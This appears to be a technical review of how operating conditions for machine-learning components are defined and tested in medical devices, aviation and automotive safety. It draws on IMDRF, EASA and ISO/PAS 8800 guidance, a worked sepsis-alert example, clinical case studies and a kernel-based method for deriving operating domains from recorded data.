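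Excessive trust also depends on operating conditions. According to Greenlight Guru, the predecessor lists heavy workload and low confidence in one's own ability among the causes. A usability test with experienced nurses on a quiet afternoon would miss both.

Annex D introduces a six-level scale of autonomy, which NSF describes as running from manual support at Level 0 to full autonomy with continuous learning at Level 5. The scale seems to combine two properties that N81 treats separately, who makes the clinical decision and who controls changes to the software. A sepsis alert that retrained itself every night but left every decision to a doctor would be hard to place on it. N81's separate features are easier to work with when describing conditions of use.

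Perhaps the most useful advice is ISO's recommendation that the analysis team include people who know the clinical workflow and the environment in which staff will use the device, as well as people who know the computing platform. ISO also says the team's knowledge can include what the data mean in clinical practice. For example, a nurse may know that someone took a patient's temperature at 06:30 and entered it after the round, when a data scientist sees only the recorded time of 08:00.

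### When the context of use differs from validation

IMDRF's draft *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (N93, April 2026) lists the risk that performance and calibration may be "misaligned" if an AI-enabled device is used in a different context from the one in which it was validated. A score is well calibrated if, for example, about 20% of the patients it gives a 20% risk turn out to have the condition. Calibration can fail even when the score still ranks patients well, such as when a hospital has far fewer sepsis cases than the one that supplied the data.

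N93 takes a more cautious approach to health records than the prediabetes example in N81. IMDRF notes that routine records reflect clinical decisions, which may have depended on cost or on what the patient wanted, so data from one health system may not represent another. It recommends that data cover patient groups, equipment, equipment settings and collection sites. Scanner models, operating systems, patient demographics and local health policies can change how a device performs.

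IMDRF describes a failure in which a device expects a data field under one name but the hospital's system uses another. It recommends verifying the connection during installation and remapping the fields if necessary. For some devices, a test on the site's past data may be enough. Complex workflows with very variable inputs may need a trial period under human supervision. One option is silent testing, in which the device runs on live data but clinicians don't see its output.

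A manufacturer can't carry out these checks before it knows who the customer is. The hospital therefore has to do part of the analysis of operating conditions, and the manufacturer has to tell it what to check. IMDRF's list of labelling elements includes compatibility requirements for inputs, known limitations, performance in subgroups, and the conditions and datasets of pre-market testing.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sets out similar expectations in a non-binding draft guidance on AI-enabled device software. According to the Johner Institute, the FDA expects a product description with an extended intended use that covers user requirements and clinical context. The manufacturer should also state which patient groups the data represent, how it collected and processed the data, which inputs the device expects, and how well the device performs in patient subgroups. A useful description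 of data collection would name the types of hospital and the equipment, because "multicentre data" could mean data from three similar university hospitals.

The FDA's separate guidance on radiological imaging is more specific. It lists sources of error in the patient (movement, implants), in the imaging (positioning, X-ray dose, the algorithm that reconstructs the picture) and in later processing (filters, software versions). The Johner Institute notes that the guidance isn't about AI but suits it well. None of these documents has a comparable list for health records, so the maker of a sepsis alert has to write its own.

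### A worked example: the sepsis alert

Here is an invented intended-use statement that covers IMDRF's seven elements.

> The software helps staff recognise possible sepsis in adults on general medical and surgical wards. Registered nurses and ward doctors use it in hospitals with electronic patient records. It is not for use in intensive care or maternity units, or for organ transplant recipients. Every hour it calculates a risk score from age, vital signs and blood results, and it alerts the patient's nurse when the score passes a threshold. The nurse then examines the patient and decides whether to call a doctor. The alert supplements routine observation, and staff must not use a low score to rule out sepsis.

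This is fairly specific for such a statement, but it omits how recent the inputs must be and how many patients each nurse has. The next table lists some of the missing conditions and where the manufacturer could record them.

| Area | Condition | Possible effect | Where to record it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient | Takes beta blockers, which slow the heart | Heart rate rises less during infection, so the score is too low | Characteristics related to safety |
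| Patient | Takes drugs that suppress the immune system | Little or no fever | Contraindications or known limitations |
| Record system | Stores temperature in Fahrenheit or under an unexpected name | The value is missing or absurd | System requirements; installation check |
| Record system | Nurses enter vital signs in batches after a round | The score describes the patient as of two hours ago | Use specification; characteristics related to safety |
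| Laboratory | Results take five hours at night and one hour by day | The score relies on an old result | Characteristics related to safety, with a limit |
| Laboratory | Doctors order a lactate test for everyone, or only when they suspect sepsis | The existence of a result means different things | Characteristics related to safety; data description |
| Staffing | Each nurse has twelve patients at night instead of six | Fewer measurements and slower responses | Use specification |
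| Workflow | The alert appears only on a desktop computer | Nobody sees it during the round | Hazard-related use scenario |

Several conditions affect both the model's input and how much staff depend on its output. Low staffing reduces the number of measurements that the model receives, and it also reduces the chance that a nurse notices a patient's problem without the alert. The alert is therefore least accurate on the nights when staff need it most. An analyst who treated staffing only as a usability issue would miss its effect on the model's input.

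The laboratory delay shows how a condition leads to harm. Lactate, a substance in the blood, often rises in severe sepsis. Suppose the hospital's laboratory closes at 10 p.m. and a van takes later samples to another site.

1. A patient develops sepsis at midnight, and a doctor orders a lactate test as part of a routine set.
2. The new result will not arrive for five hours. The software uses the last available value, which was normal.
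3. The score stays below the threshold and no alert sounds. The hazard is missing diagnostic information.
4. The nurse has twelve patients and gives priority to those with alerts. This is the hazardous situation, because a patient with sepsis now depends on an alert that isn't coming.
5. Treatment starts several hours late, and the patient's kidneys fail.

Every part of the system worked as its developers built it. The van may even have arrived on time.

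The following example uses invented numbers to estimate the risk. The hospital has 10,000 admissions a year, sepsis develops in 4% of them, and 30% of those cases begin at night, which makes 120 night cases. The alert misses 30% of these (36) when results are prompt and 60% (72) when they are late. If staff find half of the missed patients in time without the alert, the delay causes 18 more patients a year to receive late treatment.

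In practice, a manufacturer may not know the 30% and 60%. IMDRF says there is no broad agreement on how to estimate the probability of software failure, and suggests setting it to 1 and estimating the risk from other factors where possible. The alert would then miss all 120 patients, and staff would find 60 of them. This is a cautious figure for deciding whether the hazard matters at all, but it is the same for hospitals with fast and slow laboratories, so it can't show which condition to fix. The manufacturer has to measure the miss rate under each condition to find that out.

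Several controls are possible. The software could treat a lactate value older than six hours as missing and mark the score as incomplete. But at this hospital, the mark might appear beside a large share of patients every night, and nurses would soon ignore it. The manufacturer could instead limit the intended use to hospitals that return results within two hours, which is safer but excludes many small hospitals. It could also train the model to work without lactate and accept lower accuracy everywhere.

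### Three clinical cases

Three well-known studies from 2018 to 2021 show what happens when conditions like these are left out. The products and methods have since changed, so the numbers apply to the systems as they were then.

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, tested the Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of US hospitals were using. They compared its scores with sepsis cases in 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 stays, or 7%. At the hospital's alert threshold, the model raised an alert in 18% of all stays but missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases, or 67%. Only 12% of the stays with an alert involved sepsis, so staff would have had to assess about eight patients to find one with sepsis.

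The researchers also calculated the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than one without. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance. The developer had reported 0.76 to 0.83, while the Michigan study found 0.63. When the researchers included scores from up to three hours after sepsis began, the AUC rose to 0.80. By that time, doctors have often ordered tests and started treatment, and both appear in the record. A model can achieve a high AUC by using these signs that doctors are already concerned, but this doesn't help the doctors. The neglected operating condition is the point in the workflow at which the score has to be useful.

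The study covered a single health system and cannot separate the effect of timing from differences in patients or in the definition of sepsis. The developer defined sepsis using billing codes, while Wong and colleagues also used clinical criteria. Even so, a hospital planning to use the product needed to know how it would perform with the hospital's own definition and patients.

In *Variable Generalization Performance of a Deep Learning Model to Detect Pneumonia in Chest Radiographs*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) found that the hospital itself is a condition that can affect a model's performance. They used 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and Indiana University's network. In three of five comparisons, models did significantly worse on X-rays from another hospital system than on new X-rays from the system that supplied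 their training data.

Pneumonia appeared in 34% of the Mount Sinai images but only about 1% of those from the NIH. A network could identify which of the two an image came from more than 99.9% of the time, helped by details such as the metal markers technicians place in the corner. Knowing the hospital was almost enough to score well, since ranking the combined test images by their hospital's pneumonia rate alone gave an AUC of 0.861. A pneumonia model trained on images from both hospitals scored 0.931 on the combined test images and 0.815 on images from Indiana, where the difference in rates between the two hospitals was no help.

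Although nobody would list "style of corner marker" in an intended-use statement, a team that had listed the hospital, scanner and department as conditions would have had a reason to compare pneumonia rates across them before training. Pooling data from several hospitals, which is common advice, did not solve the problem here because their pneumonia rates differed so much.

*A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) reports on a Google system that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. The researchers observed and interviewed staff at 11 clinics in Thailand. The system had performed about as well as specialists in earlier tests, but conditions in the clinics caused problems. In the first six months of use there, it rejected 393 of 1,838 images (21%) because their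 quality was too low to grade.

Poor lighting was a major cause of rejected images. Pupils widen in the dark, which makes the retina easier to photograph, but only two of the clinics had a dedicated room that staff could darken. Patients whose images the system rejected were supposed to see a specialist elsewhere, even when a nurse could see nothing wrong in the picture. Slow internet connections also held up the queue. At one clinic the connection failed for two hours, and staff screened about 100 people that day instead of 200.

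Rejecting poor images is a sensible way to protect accuracy, and the study did not report that the system misdiagnosed these patients. But some people had to travel for an unnecessary appointment or went unscreened, and IMDRF now recommends counting this kind of indirect harm. IEC 62366-1 already treated lighting as part of the use environment, so the team could have recorded the lighting conditions there. Visiting a few clinics before setting the image-quality threshold would have shown how dark the rooms could get.

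## Refining system conditions into input conditions for the learned component

A driving ODD may permit rain up to 2.5 mm per hour, but the road-object detector receives only images. In those images, drops on the windscreen hide part of the road, spray from a lorry reduces contrast and headlights reflect off the wet surface. The team has to turn the permitted weather into a description of such images before it can collect data or set limits for the detector.

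ISO 26262 and ARP4754B both have engineers divide a system's requirements among its parts, but neither explains how to do this for a learned component. The system's operating conditions are also often too vague to translate into input conditions. According to *Specifying Operational Design Domain in Autonomous Driving for Comprehensive Data Evaluation*, existing ODD definitions are often so ambiguous that developers struggle to check whether a dataset contains the specified conditions.

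Even an exact figure changes on its way to the model. In a simple camera, an object of height H at distance D takes up

h = fH / D

pixels, where f is the focal length measured in pixels. For a picture 1,920 pixels wide that covers a 60° field of view, f is about 1,660. An adult 1.7 m tall is then 35 pixels high at 80 m, and a child 1.1 m tall is 23. If the manufacturer switches to a 100° lens to see more of each junction, the adult shrinks to 17 pixels. The driving ODD hasn't changed, but the detector now has a much harder job.

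### EASA's component ODD

In aviation, EASA covers this step in objective DA-03 of its 2024 concept paper. The applicant defines the parameters of the component ODD and traces each one to the matching parameter of the operational domain (OD), if there is one. A parameter's range can be narrower than in the OD, which limits the design to conditions in which the model performs as required. In exceptional cases, one or a few ranges can be wider, to improve the model's performance. As in the OD, the range of one parameter may depend on the value of another.

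Some parameters have no counterpart in the OD. EASA's examples are the brightness and contrast characteristics of a camera, blur from vibration, and the sensitivity and directionality of a microphone. The next table shows how part of the runway system's OD might translate into input conditions for the component. The component's figures are invented.

| Operational domain | Component ODD | Relation |
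|---|---|---|
| Vertical path angle of 1.8° to 5.2° | 1.5° to 5.5° | Wider, so that training data extend past the system's limits |
| Hard-surface runway of any width | Runway at least 8 pixels wide in the picture | Narrower for small or distant runways |
| Visibility of at least 5 km | Runway differs from its surroundings by at least 10% of the brightness range | Translated |
| Sun at least 10° above the horizon | At most 1% of pixels overexposed | Translated |
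| No entry | Motion blur of at most 3 pixels | New |
| No entry | Dirt hides at most 2% of the picture | New |

The second row affects the whole system. With the 60° camera, a 20 m wide runway is 8 pixels wide only when the aircraft is within about 4.1 km. The OD starts at 6 km, so on a small airfield the aircraft flies almost 2 km inside the system's domain but outside the component's. The designers have to withhold guidance on that stretch, find another source for it or shorten the OD.

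Blur shows why the component needs its own parameters. Suppose turbulence turns the camera at 10° per second. In a 10-millisecond exposure, the camera turns 0.1°, which blurs the image over about 3 pixels. In dimmer light it may need 30 milliseconds, which increases the blur to almost 9 pixels. A runway 30 m wide is only about 8 pixels across at 6 km, so the blur is as wide as the runway. The OD might permit both the turbulence and the dim light, and a pilot would barely notice either. The problem comes from their combination with the camera's exposure time, which no one writing the concept of operations would have had reason to mention.

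Dirt on the lens, such as an insect, is easy to miss for a different reason. It is neither weather nor geography, and it travels with the aircraft between airfields. Kaakai and colleagues sort parameters into environmental, operational and system health groups. Dirt fits in the last group, which records whether the component has to cope with deterioration, failed sensors or other damage. The sorting is imperfect, because they class blur as environmental although the aircraft's own engine may cause it.

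A limit on blur or dirt doesn't follow from anything in the system's requirements, so in aviation it is a derived requirement. Objectives DA-08 and DA-09 require the applicant to pass it back to the system engineers, validate it and work out its effect on the safety assessment. If a dirt limit weren't passed back, only the data scientists would know about it, and pilots could fly with dirty cameras. Once it is passed back, somebody has to decide who cleans the lens and how the crew will know that it needs cleaning.

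EASA also expects experts to review the result under DA-07, some familiar with system integration and others with component development. They check whether the parameters, ranges and links between ranges are correct and complete, including conditions defined only in words, such as the season. The process is iterative, and the applicant may stop refining the component ODD once the model meets its performance requirements. A team can exploit this rule by removing every condition in which the network performs badly. The remaining ODD may be accurate, but the system then has to operate without the component in the removed conditions. Reviewers should therefore check how the ranges changed as well as their final values.

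The concept paper doesn't explain how to choose the parameters. EASA expects the definitions to come from industry standards, but ED-324/ARP6983 isn't finished, and EASA's NPA 2025-07 may change the objectives. For now, applicants have to justify their own choice of parameters.

### ISO/PAS 8800 and the traffic-sign detector

For cars, clause 9.5.3 of ISO/PAS 8800 covers refining the input space. Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (BSI), applies the document to a component that finds traffic signs in video.

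Hawkins splits the input space into a semantic and a syntactic part. The driving ODD, written in the ISO 34503 format, defines the semantic input space, which is what the images may show. The syntactic input space is the form in which the data arrive, such as image size and resolution. Developers extend both step by step, adding to the semantic space as they learn which features of the road affect the output and to the syntactic space as they choose the sensors.

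The difference matters when a team reuses data. In the BSI example, the vehicle will drive in the UK, but the roughly 52,000 images come from Germany. Their form is suitable because the German camera performs comparably and has identical resolution, but their content is only partly suitable because some of the signs don't exist on British roads. The developers remove the images of those signs, but the dataset still lacks any British sign that isn't used in Germany.

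Pre-processing software enforces part of the syntactic definition before a picture reaches the model. It evens out light levels, removes sensor noise and resizes the picture. It may also reject pictures that are too dark or too noisy, or that show damage to the camera, such as dead pixels. Developers can then assume that the model's inputs meet these criteria. A rejected picture may trigger a safe state for the whole vehicle, so if the limits are too strict, the car may keep stopping in places where the model would have worked. Limits that were too strict also caused problems in the Thai eye clinics.

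For the semantic half, Hawkins gives a simplified list of features over which the model has to keep its performance:

| Feature | Values |
|---|---|
| Rain | None, low, medium, high |
| Fog | None, low, medium, high |
| Glare angle | None, 0, 30, 60 |
| Ambient light | Normal, bright, dark |
| Obscuration | None, 10%, 50% |
| Damage | None, minor, severe |

The target is a mean average precision of at least 0.90 for stop signs. This score combines missed signs, false detections and position errors. Developers choose features based on the operating environment and the known weaknesses of the learning method. They can find these weaknesses by running simulations, altering existing images or doing laboratory studies.

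The feature list is easy to use but omits the units of the driving ODD. Someone who labels a photograph "medium rain" can't tell whether it shows more than 2.5 mm per hour. Fog is described on three different scales: the driving ODD can give an optical range in metres, the feature list uses four words, and the test uses a "haze" setting between 0 and 1 that the developers apply to clear pictures. The selected model keeps its score of 0.90 up to a haze of 0.5, but it is unclear how thick a fog that setting represents.

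A haze setting can be roughly converted into an optical range in fog. If a haze of 0.5 replaces half of each pixel's brightness with uniform grey, it corresponds to fog that lets through half the light from an object. Fog lets through a fraction e^(−3D/V) of the light over a distance D, where V is the optical range, the distance at which 5% remains. For a sign 80 m away, half the light gets through when V is about 350 m, so the model would just cope with a stop sign at that distance in such fog. In the same fog, a sign 40 m away loses only 29% of its light. Because real fog hides far objects more than near ones, no single haze setting reproduces it across a whole picture. Photographs taken in fog of measured thickness would be a better check, and the team would need only enough to test the conversion.

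ISO/PAS 8800 also requires developers to report back when the component meets its safety requirements in only part of the input space. They have to identify that part and report it to the team responsible for the encompassing system. The sign detector's developers would report that it doesn't meet its requirements in thick fog, and the vehicle team could exclude thick fog from the driving ODD or rely on another source of information, such as a map.

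The BSI example differs from EASA's method mainly in its documentation. EASA gives the component its own ODD, whose entries trace to the OD. The BSI example uses the driving ODD itself as the semantic half of the component's input space and describes the data format separately. This saves a document, but nobody has to write down how a limit in one half affects the other, which allowed the fog scales to diverge. A car maker could fix this with little work by adding a traced table like the one for the runway camera.

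### Sorting data by its position in the domain

Once the domain has limits, a team can check where a piece of data lies relative to them. Kaakai and colleagues proposed categories for this in 2023, as part of the work on ED-324/ARP6983. They called their approach data-centric, in contrast to the driving scenarios that car makers usually start with. EASA's 2024 concept paper uses the same terms for the categories.

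In their example, a learned component works only during take-off. Its operational design domain (ODD) covers altitudes from −1,300 to 15,000 feet and Mach numbers (speed as a fraction of the speed of sound) from 0 to 0.4. The developers have too few records of take-offs below sea level to train on, so they limit the model to altitudes of 0 feet and above. A take-off at −1,000 feet is therefore inside the component's ODD but outside the model's domain, and the software around the model has to intercept the input and switch to another function.

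The table gives the categories from the model's point of view.

| Category | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal | In the interior of the domain | Mach 0.225 at 14,000 ft |
| Edge case | One parameter at its limit | Mach 0.1 at 0 ft |
| Feasible corner case | Several parameters at their limits, in a combination that can occur | Mach 0.4 at 0 ft |
| Infeasible corner case | Several parameters at their limits, in a combination that cannot occur | Mach 0 at 15,000 ft, where there are no runways |
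| Outlier | Outside the domain | Mach 0.4 at −1,300 ft |
| Inlier | A wrong value that happens to fall inside | 20,000 ft recorded as 2,000 ft |
| Novelty | Inside on the listed parameters, but outside once a missing parameter is added | Mach 0.3 at 14,000 ft in warmer air than the training data covered |

Kaakai and colleagues' published definition of a corner case requires only "at least one" parameter to be at its limit, which would make every edge case also a corner case. The examples show that they mean two or more.

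A label such as "nominal" or "edge case" applies to data only relative to a particular domain. A take-off at Mach 0.1 and 0 feet is an edge case for the model, whose domain ends at sea level, but nominal for the component, whose domain extends down to −1,300 feet. A supplier and a customer who both report "good results on edge cases" may therefore have tested different conditions.

Outliers are the simplest category of out-of-domain data, and a range check will catch them. Some reveal mistakes in the domain. For example, heavy cargo aircraft often exceed Mach 0.4 during take-off, so if the developers meant to include them, the speed limit in the component ODD is too low. Kaakai and colleagues therefore want developers to examine outliers found in service and correct the domain where necessary.

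Inliers and novelties are harder to detect because both pass every range check. A lactate result in a hospital record, for example, can become an inlier if its unit is lost. Laboratories report lactate in either mg/dL or mmol/L, and a normal value of 9 mg/dL equals 1 mmol/L. Without the unit, the sepsis alert reads the result as 9 mmol/L, which is believable for a very sick patient. Kaakai and colleagues suggest comparing the input with a second, independent source.

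In the example of a novelty, the missing parameter is air temperature. Sound travels faster in warm air, so the same airspeed gives a lower Mach number on a hot day. A model that receives only altitude and Mach number can't distinguish a hot day from a cold one, so it may return the wrong answer for the conditions. A monitor can't check a parameter that nobody has listed. Kaakai and colleagues point out that if the software could detect a novelty, the developers would already have included the relevant parameter. A check can sometimes catch the effect, if the model's answer falls outside a plausible range. Otherwise, the only protection is to identify parameters carefully during development.

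The approach represents dependence between parameters by the shape of the region they can occupy. Separate limits on altitude and speed would give a rectangle, but the permitted speeds change with altitude, so the aircraft's overall flight envelope is an irregular hexagon. The rectangle's infeasible corners show where it extends beyond the envelope. This works well on paper with two parameters. But n parameters give a box with 2ⁿ corners, or 1,024 for ten parameters, and someone has to decide which corners can occur. Kaakai and colleagues don't provide a notation or a calculation for this.

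### Deriving the domain from recorded data

If experts can't define the shape of the operating region, it might be possible to derive it from recorded data. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, start from records of conditions in which a system is supposed to work. Each record is a list of numbers, such as altitude, speed and climb rate. The simplest way to enclose the records is a convex hull, the smallest shape without dents or holes that contains them all. But the hull also encloses any gaps between the records, even if they contain combinations that are unsafe or physically impossible.

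Christensen and colleagues instead treat each record as an anchor point and surround it with a kernel, a function that equals 1 at the anchor and falls towards 0 with distance. With one parameter, the kernel for the anchor xᵢ is

αᵢ(x) = exp(−(x − xᵢ)² / 2σᵢ²),

where σᵢ is its width. The combined affinity of a condition x is

α(x) = 1 − ∏(1 − αᵢ(x)).

The same formula gives the probability that at least one of several independent events happens. Affinity behaves similarly, though it isn't a probability. It is high if one anchor is close or several are moderately close, and it can never exceed 1. A condition belongs to the domain if its affinity reaches a threshold.

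Take two anchors, at 0 and 2, both with a width of 1, and a threshold of 0.5.

| Condition | Affinity to the anchor at 0 | Affinity to the anchor at 2 | Combined affinity | In the domain? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.85 | Yes |
| 4 | 0.0003 | 0.14 | 0.14 | No |

The full domain runs from about −1.18 to 3.18. Nobody has recorded anything above 2, so the part above 2 is an extrapolation, and its length depends on the width.

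A team may also know of conditions that must stay outside the domain. Suppose 3.5 is one of them, and its affinity is 0.33 when the team allows at most 0.1. The procedure finds the kernel that contributes most to that affinity, here the one at 2, and multiplies its squared width by a fixed factor. With a factor of 0.5, the affinity at 3.5 falls to 0.11 after one step and to 0.01 after two. The upper limit of the domain falls from 3.18 to 2.60. Excluding one condition can also slightly lower the affinity of other conditions, and here the affinity at 1 falls from 0.85 to 0.66.

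In the full method, the software first merges records that are closer together than the recording equipment can distinguish, so that an aircraft cruising in the same state for an hour doesn't count thousands of times. It then calculates the kernel widths from the median distance between each anchor and its nearest neighbour. Anchors in dense regions get a width of up to √(ln N) times that median, where N is the number of anchors, while isolated anchors get much narrower kernels. For 1,000 anchors, the maximum multiplier is about 2.6.

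The software sets the threshold using records that the team has held back. If the team accepts wrongly excluding 10% of valid conditions, the software chooses a threshold that about 10% of these records fall below. This error rate applies to future records only if they come from the same source as the held-back ones.

### Benchmarks and the collision-avoidance case

Christensen and colleagues first tested the method on artificial domains whose true shape they knew. They measured the overlap between the true and derived regions as the area they share divided by the total area they cover, so a perfect match scores 1. The threshold was 0.5.

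| True shape | Kernel method | Convex hull |
|---|---|---|
| Two separate blobs | 0.855 | 0.488 |
| Banana | 0.775 | 0.338 |
| Ring | 0.892 | 0.898 |

The hull performs slightly better on the ring, but it classifies the hole in the middle as safe. The points it wrongly accepts lie 0.358 from the true boundary on average, compared with 0.144 for the kernel method, whose errors form a thin band around the edge.

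The hull is a weak baseline, however. Statisticians have long had other ways to enclose a set of data points, including kernel density estimation, which is closely related to the new method. The new method came within 0.016 of the best of these on a standard measure of how well a method ranks points inside the domain above points outside it. Its advantage is instead that its results are reproducible. The same records give the same domain in any order, and with suitable scaling the choice between feet and metres makes no difference, so a certification authority could rerun the calculation and expect the same answer.

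The researchers also tried 72 combinations of settings for the outside points. In every one, the procedure pushed all of those points below the limit and excluded at most 5% of the valid test points that had been inside the domain.

The weakest result came from a sparse domain with five parameters. Overlap with the true domain was at most 0.029 with the threshold at 0.5 and the standard rule for kernel widths, but reached 0.591 with narrower kernels. Calibrating the threshold kept the rate of wrong exclusions at its target, but a method this sensitive to kernel width in five dimensions needs careful checking before it is used on a component with ten or twenty parameters.

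As a practical case, Christensen and colleagues used two neural-network versions of the ACAS X collision-avoidance system, one that advises pilots to climb or descend and one that advises them to turn. The vertical version supplied 622,110 anchors and the horizontal version 385,925. Experts had already defined each version's domain, so the researchers could compare it with the derived domain on a million test conditions.

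| Result at the threshold for 10% wrong exclusions | Vertical | Horizontal |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 0.9923 | 0.9861 |
| Accepted conditions that belong to the written domain | Over 99% | Over 99% |
| Conditions in the written domain that the method accepts | 59.2% | 46.1% |

The first percentage is reassuring because the method almost never accepted a condition that the experts had excluded. If it had accepted every test condition, only 78.9% and 73.8% of them would have belonged to the written domains. The second percentage is poor because the method rejected 41% of the valid conditions for the vertical version and 54% for the horizontal one, although the researchers had allowed for 10%. These rates aren't directly comparable with the 10%, which applies to conditions like those in the records, and the records don't cover large parts of the written domain.

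In another experiment, the researchers marked one region of the vertical domain as forbidden. They drew 20,000 anchors from the rest of the domain and used all 62,192 records in the forbidden region as outside points. The procedure took 4,389 steps and shrank 235 kernels before every outside point had an affinity below 0.01. The convex hull wrongly accepted 54.7% of held-out points from the forbidden region. The kernel method accepted 4.2% without outside points and 0.55% with them.

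### Expert lists and recorded data

Experts are good at naming individual conditions but often miss how they combine. Ten parameters form 45 pairs and 120 groups of three, too many to discuss in a review meeting. A pilot will mention low sun and a wet runway, but may not think of sunlight reflecting off the runway when an aircraft lands towards the sun just after a shower. Recorded flights would include this combination if it occurred, even if nobody had thought of it.

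Records have the opposite fault, because they show the conditions a system has operated in, not those it may operate in. Suppose a flying school records a thousand approaches for the runway system. Its pilots fly in good weather, mostly to the same runway, and instructors interrupt any approach that becomes too steep. A domain derived from these records would describe the school's habits, so it would exclude a safe approach to an unfamiliar airfield and include any bad practice the school had tolerated.

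Christensen and colleagues acknowledge that their domain reflects where data are dense, so unsafe conditions that appear in the records stay inside unless someone marks them. The constraint excludes only the points listed as outside, so an unsafe region with no listed points may remain partly in the domain. Deciding which records count as outside still requires expert judgement. The researchers haven't tested the method with incorrect labels or with service conditions that differ from those in development. They present it as a support for expert work.

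Comparing the two domains and investigating where they differ is probably the most productive way to use them. A condition that the experts permit but the data don't support needs either more data or a narrower limit. Much of the 41% in the vertical collision-avoidance case would fall into this category. A recorded condition that the experts excluded may mean that the written limit is too tight, that crews are using the system where they shouldn't, or that a sensor recorded the wrong value.

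Christensen and colleagues also propose a formal test that treats two domains as similar if they generate the same set of outputs, apart from negligible differences in the inputs. In their example, a triangle of number pairs and an interval count as similar because adding the numbers in each pair gives every value from 0 to 2, as the interval does. The test doesn't help much here because a camera and a radar that both report distances from 0 to 6 km would also have similar domains, even though fog affects them very differently.

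### Why ranges cannot fully describe a picture

For some components, a list of ranges fully describes the input. The collision-avoidance network receives a few numbers, such as the height difference and the two climb rates, and each can have its own limits and defined relationships to the others.

*Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on railway applications, reproduces the limits that experts set for a system that detects weld defects. The limits cover image brightness, rotation of up to 30° either way and a shift of the workpiece by up to 5 mm. These three parameters may well be enough to define the input conditions in a factory, where the lamp, camera and type of part stay the same and nothing else should appear in the image.

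A road or runway camera has no such protection. A colour picture of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels contains about 6.2 million numbers. Twenty named parameters restrict those numbers only slightly, so an enormous variety of pictures share the same twenty values. For example, randomly shuffling the pixels of a runway photograph leaves its average brightness and overall contrast unchanged, although the runway is no longer visible. A limit on sharpness might exclude the shuffled picture, but it wouldn't exclude a sharp, well-lit photograph of a car park.

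More parameters help, but the most important conditions concern what the picture means, such as "the picture shows a runway", and nobody can write these as ranges of pixel values. EASA accepts that some parameters will need what it calls a semantic approach, especially in computer vision. People therefore have to define terms such as "worn markings" and agree on which pictures they fit. Two reviewers may disagree about whether a particular runway's markings are worn in a way they never would about an altitude.

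The kernel method has the same problem, because it needs a short list of numbers for each condition. Distances between raw pixels are no use here, so developers can train another network to reduce each picture to a few dozen numbers that reflect its content, and then measure distances between those. But Christensen and colleagues left learned detectors out of their comparison, because each would need its own training, assurance and ODD.

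## Converting operating conditions into datasets, test coverage and error targets

Once a team has described the conditions its learned component will meet, it still has to show that the component works in them. This means collecting data from those conditions, checking how much of the domain the data cover, measuring the errors and comparing the result with a target. The documents in all three sectors call for most of these steps but leave the developer to set the numbers.

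### Completeness and representativeness

A dataset is complete if it contains enough examples from every part of the component's domain. It is representative if conditions appear in it as often as they will in use. These two properties conflict when a dangerous condition is rare. If one in 10,000 of a car's encounters with pedestrians involves someone lying in the road, a representative set of 10,000 encounters contains one such case on average and has a 37% chance of containing none. Adding 500 staged pictures of people lying in the road makes the set more complete but less representative.

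EASA describes representative data as sampled independently and "uniformly (according to the right distribution)" from the input space. The word "uniformly" could mislead, because sampling every condition equally would help completeness but would match real use only if all conditions were equally common.

Completeness is easier to check for older kinds of safety data than for image datasets. *Ensuring Dataset Quality for Machine Learning Certification* (2020) gives the example of an airport database, which is complete if it contains every runway and taxiway in France. Nobody can list every picture a camera might take of those runways, so a team building an image dataset has to use a statistical criterion.

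Salay and Czarnecki's *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018), an assessment of ISO 26262's software requirements, proposes that coverage should depend on risk. Higher-risk inputs would appear more often in the data, so that the component makes fewer errors on them. This is sensible for training, but it distorts any error rate calculated by simply counting errors. EASA asks for the training, validation and test sets to be both complete and representative. A team that adds rare cases therefore needs to record how common each condition really is, so that it can correct for the additions later.

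### What the documents ask for

EASA has the applicant write data quality requirements before collecting data (objective DA-04) and then verify the data against them (DM-07). To check completeness, it suggests dividing the component ODD into boxes, each with one range per parameter, and counting the data points in every box. The applicant decides how large the boxes are and how many points are enough. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) points to a similar gap in DM-08: test data must cover the whole ODD with "the necessary level of completeness and representativeness", but EASA doesn't explain how to demonstrate that level.

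For simple parameters such as altitude or image brightness, EASA suggests standard statistical tests that compare the distribution in the data with the expected one. It warns that these tests may not be enough for images, since nobody can codify every possible background. In safety-related applications, the test set must share no data points with the training and validation sets. EASA might accept some overlap in low-criticality applications, but doesn't specify how much.

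Under ISO/PAS 8800, developers derive data requirements from the component's safety requirements and input space. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil et al., 2025) lists nine properties that developers apply for this purpose, including completeness, independence and representativeness. Completeness extends to metadata, such as the weather and time of day for each picture. A team that hasn't recorded the weather can't count its rainy pictures. The paper describes existing standards as high-level guidance and proposes turning each property into measurable requirements.

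ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), has separate subclauses on quantitative targets, thresholds and dataset verification. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) objects that the standard assumes somebody has already divided the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into error rates for the AI component. It says nobody has done this for Level 3 systems.

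ISO/TS 24971-2 likewise leaves the manufacturer to set the numbers, which NSF considers arguably appropriate for a technical specification. The guidance best suits devices for which developers can define and test the right answers and acceptance criteria. This is harder for sepsis, because doctors may disagree about which patients had it.

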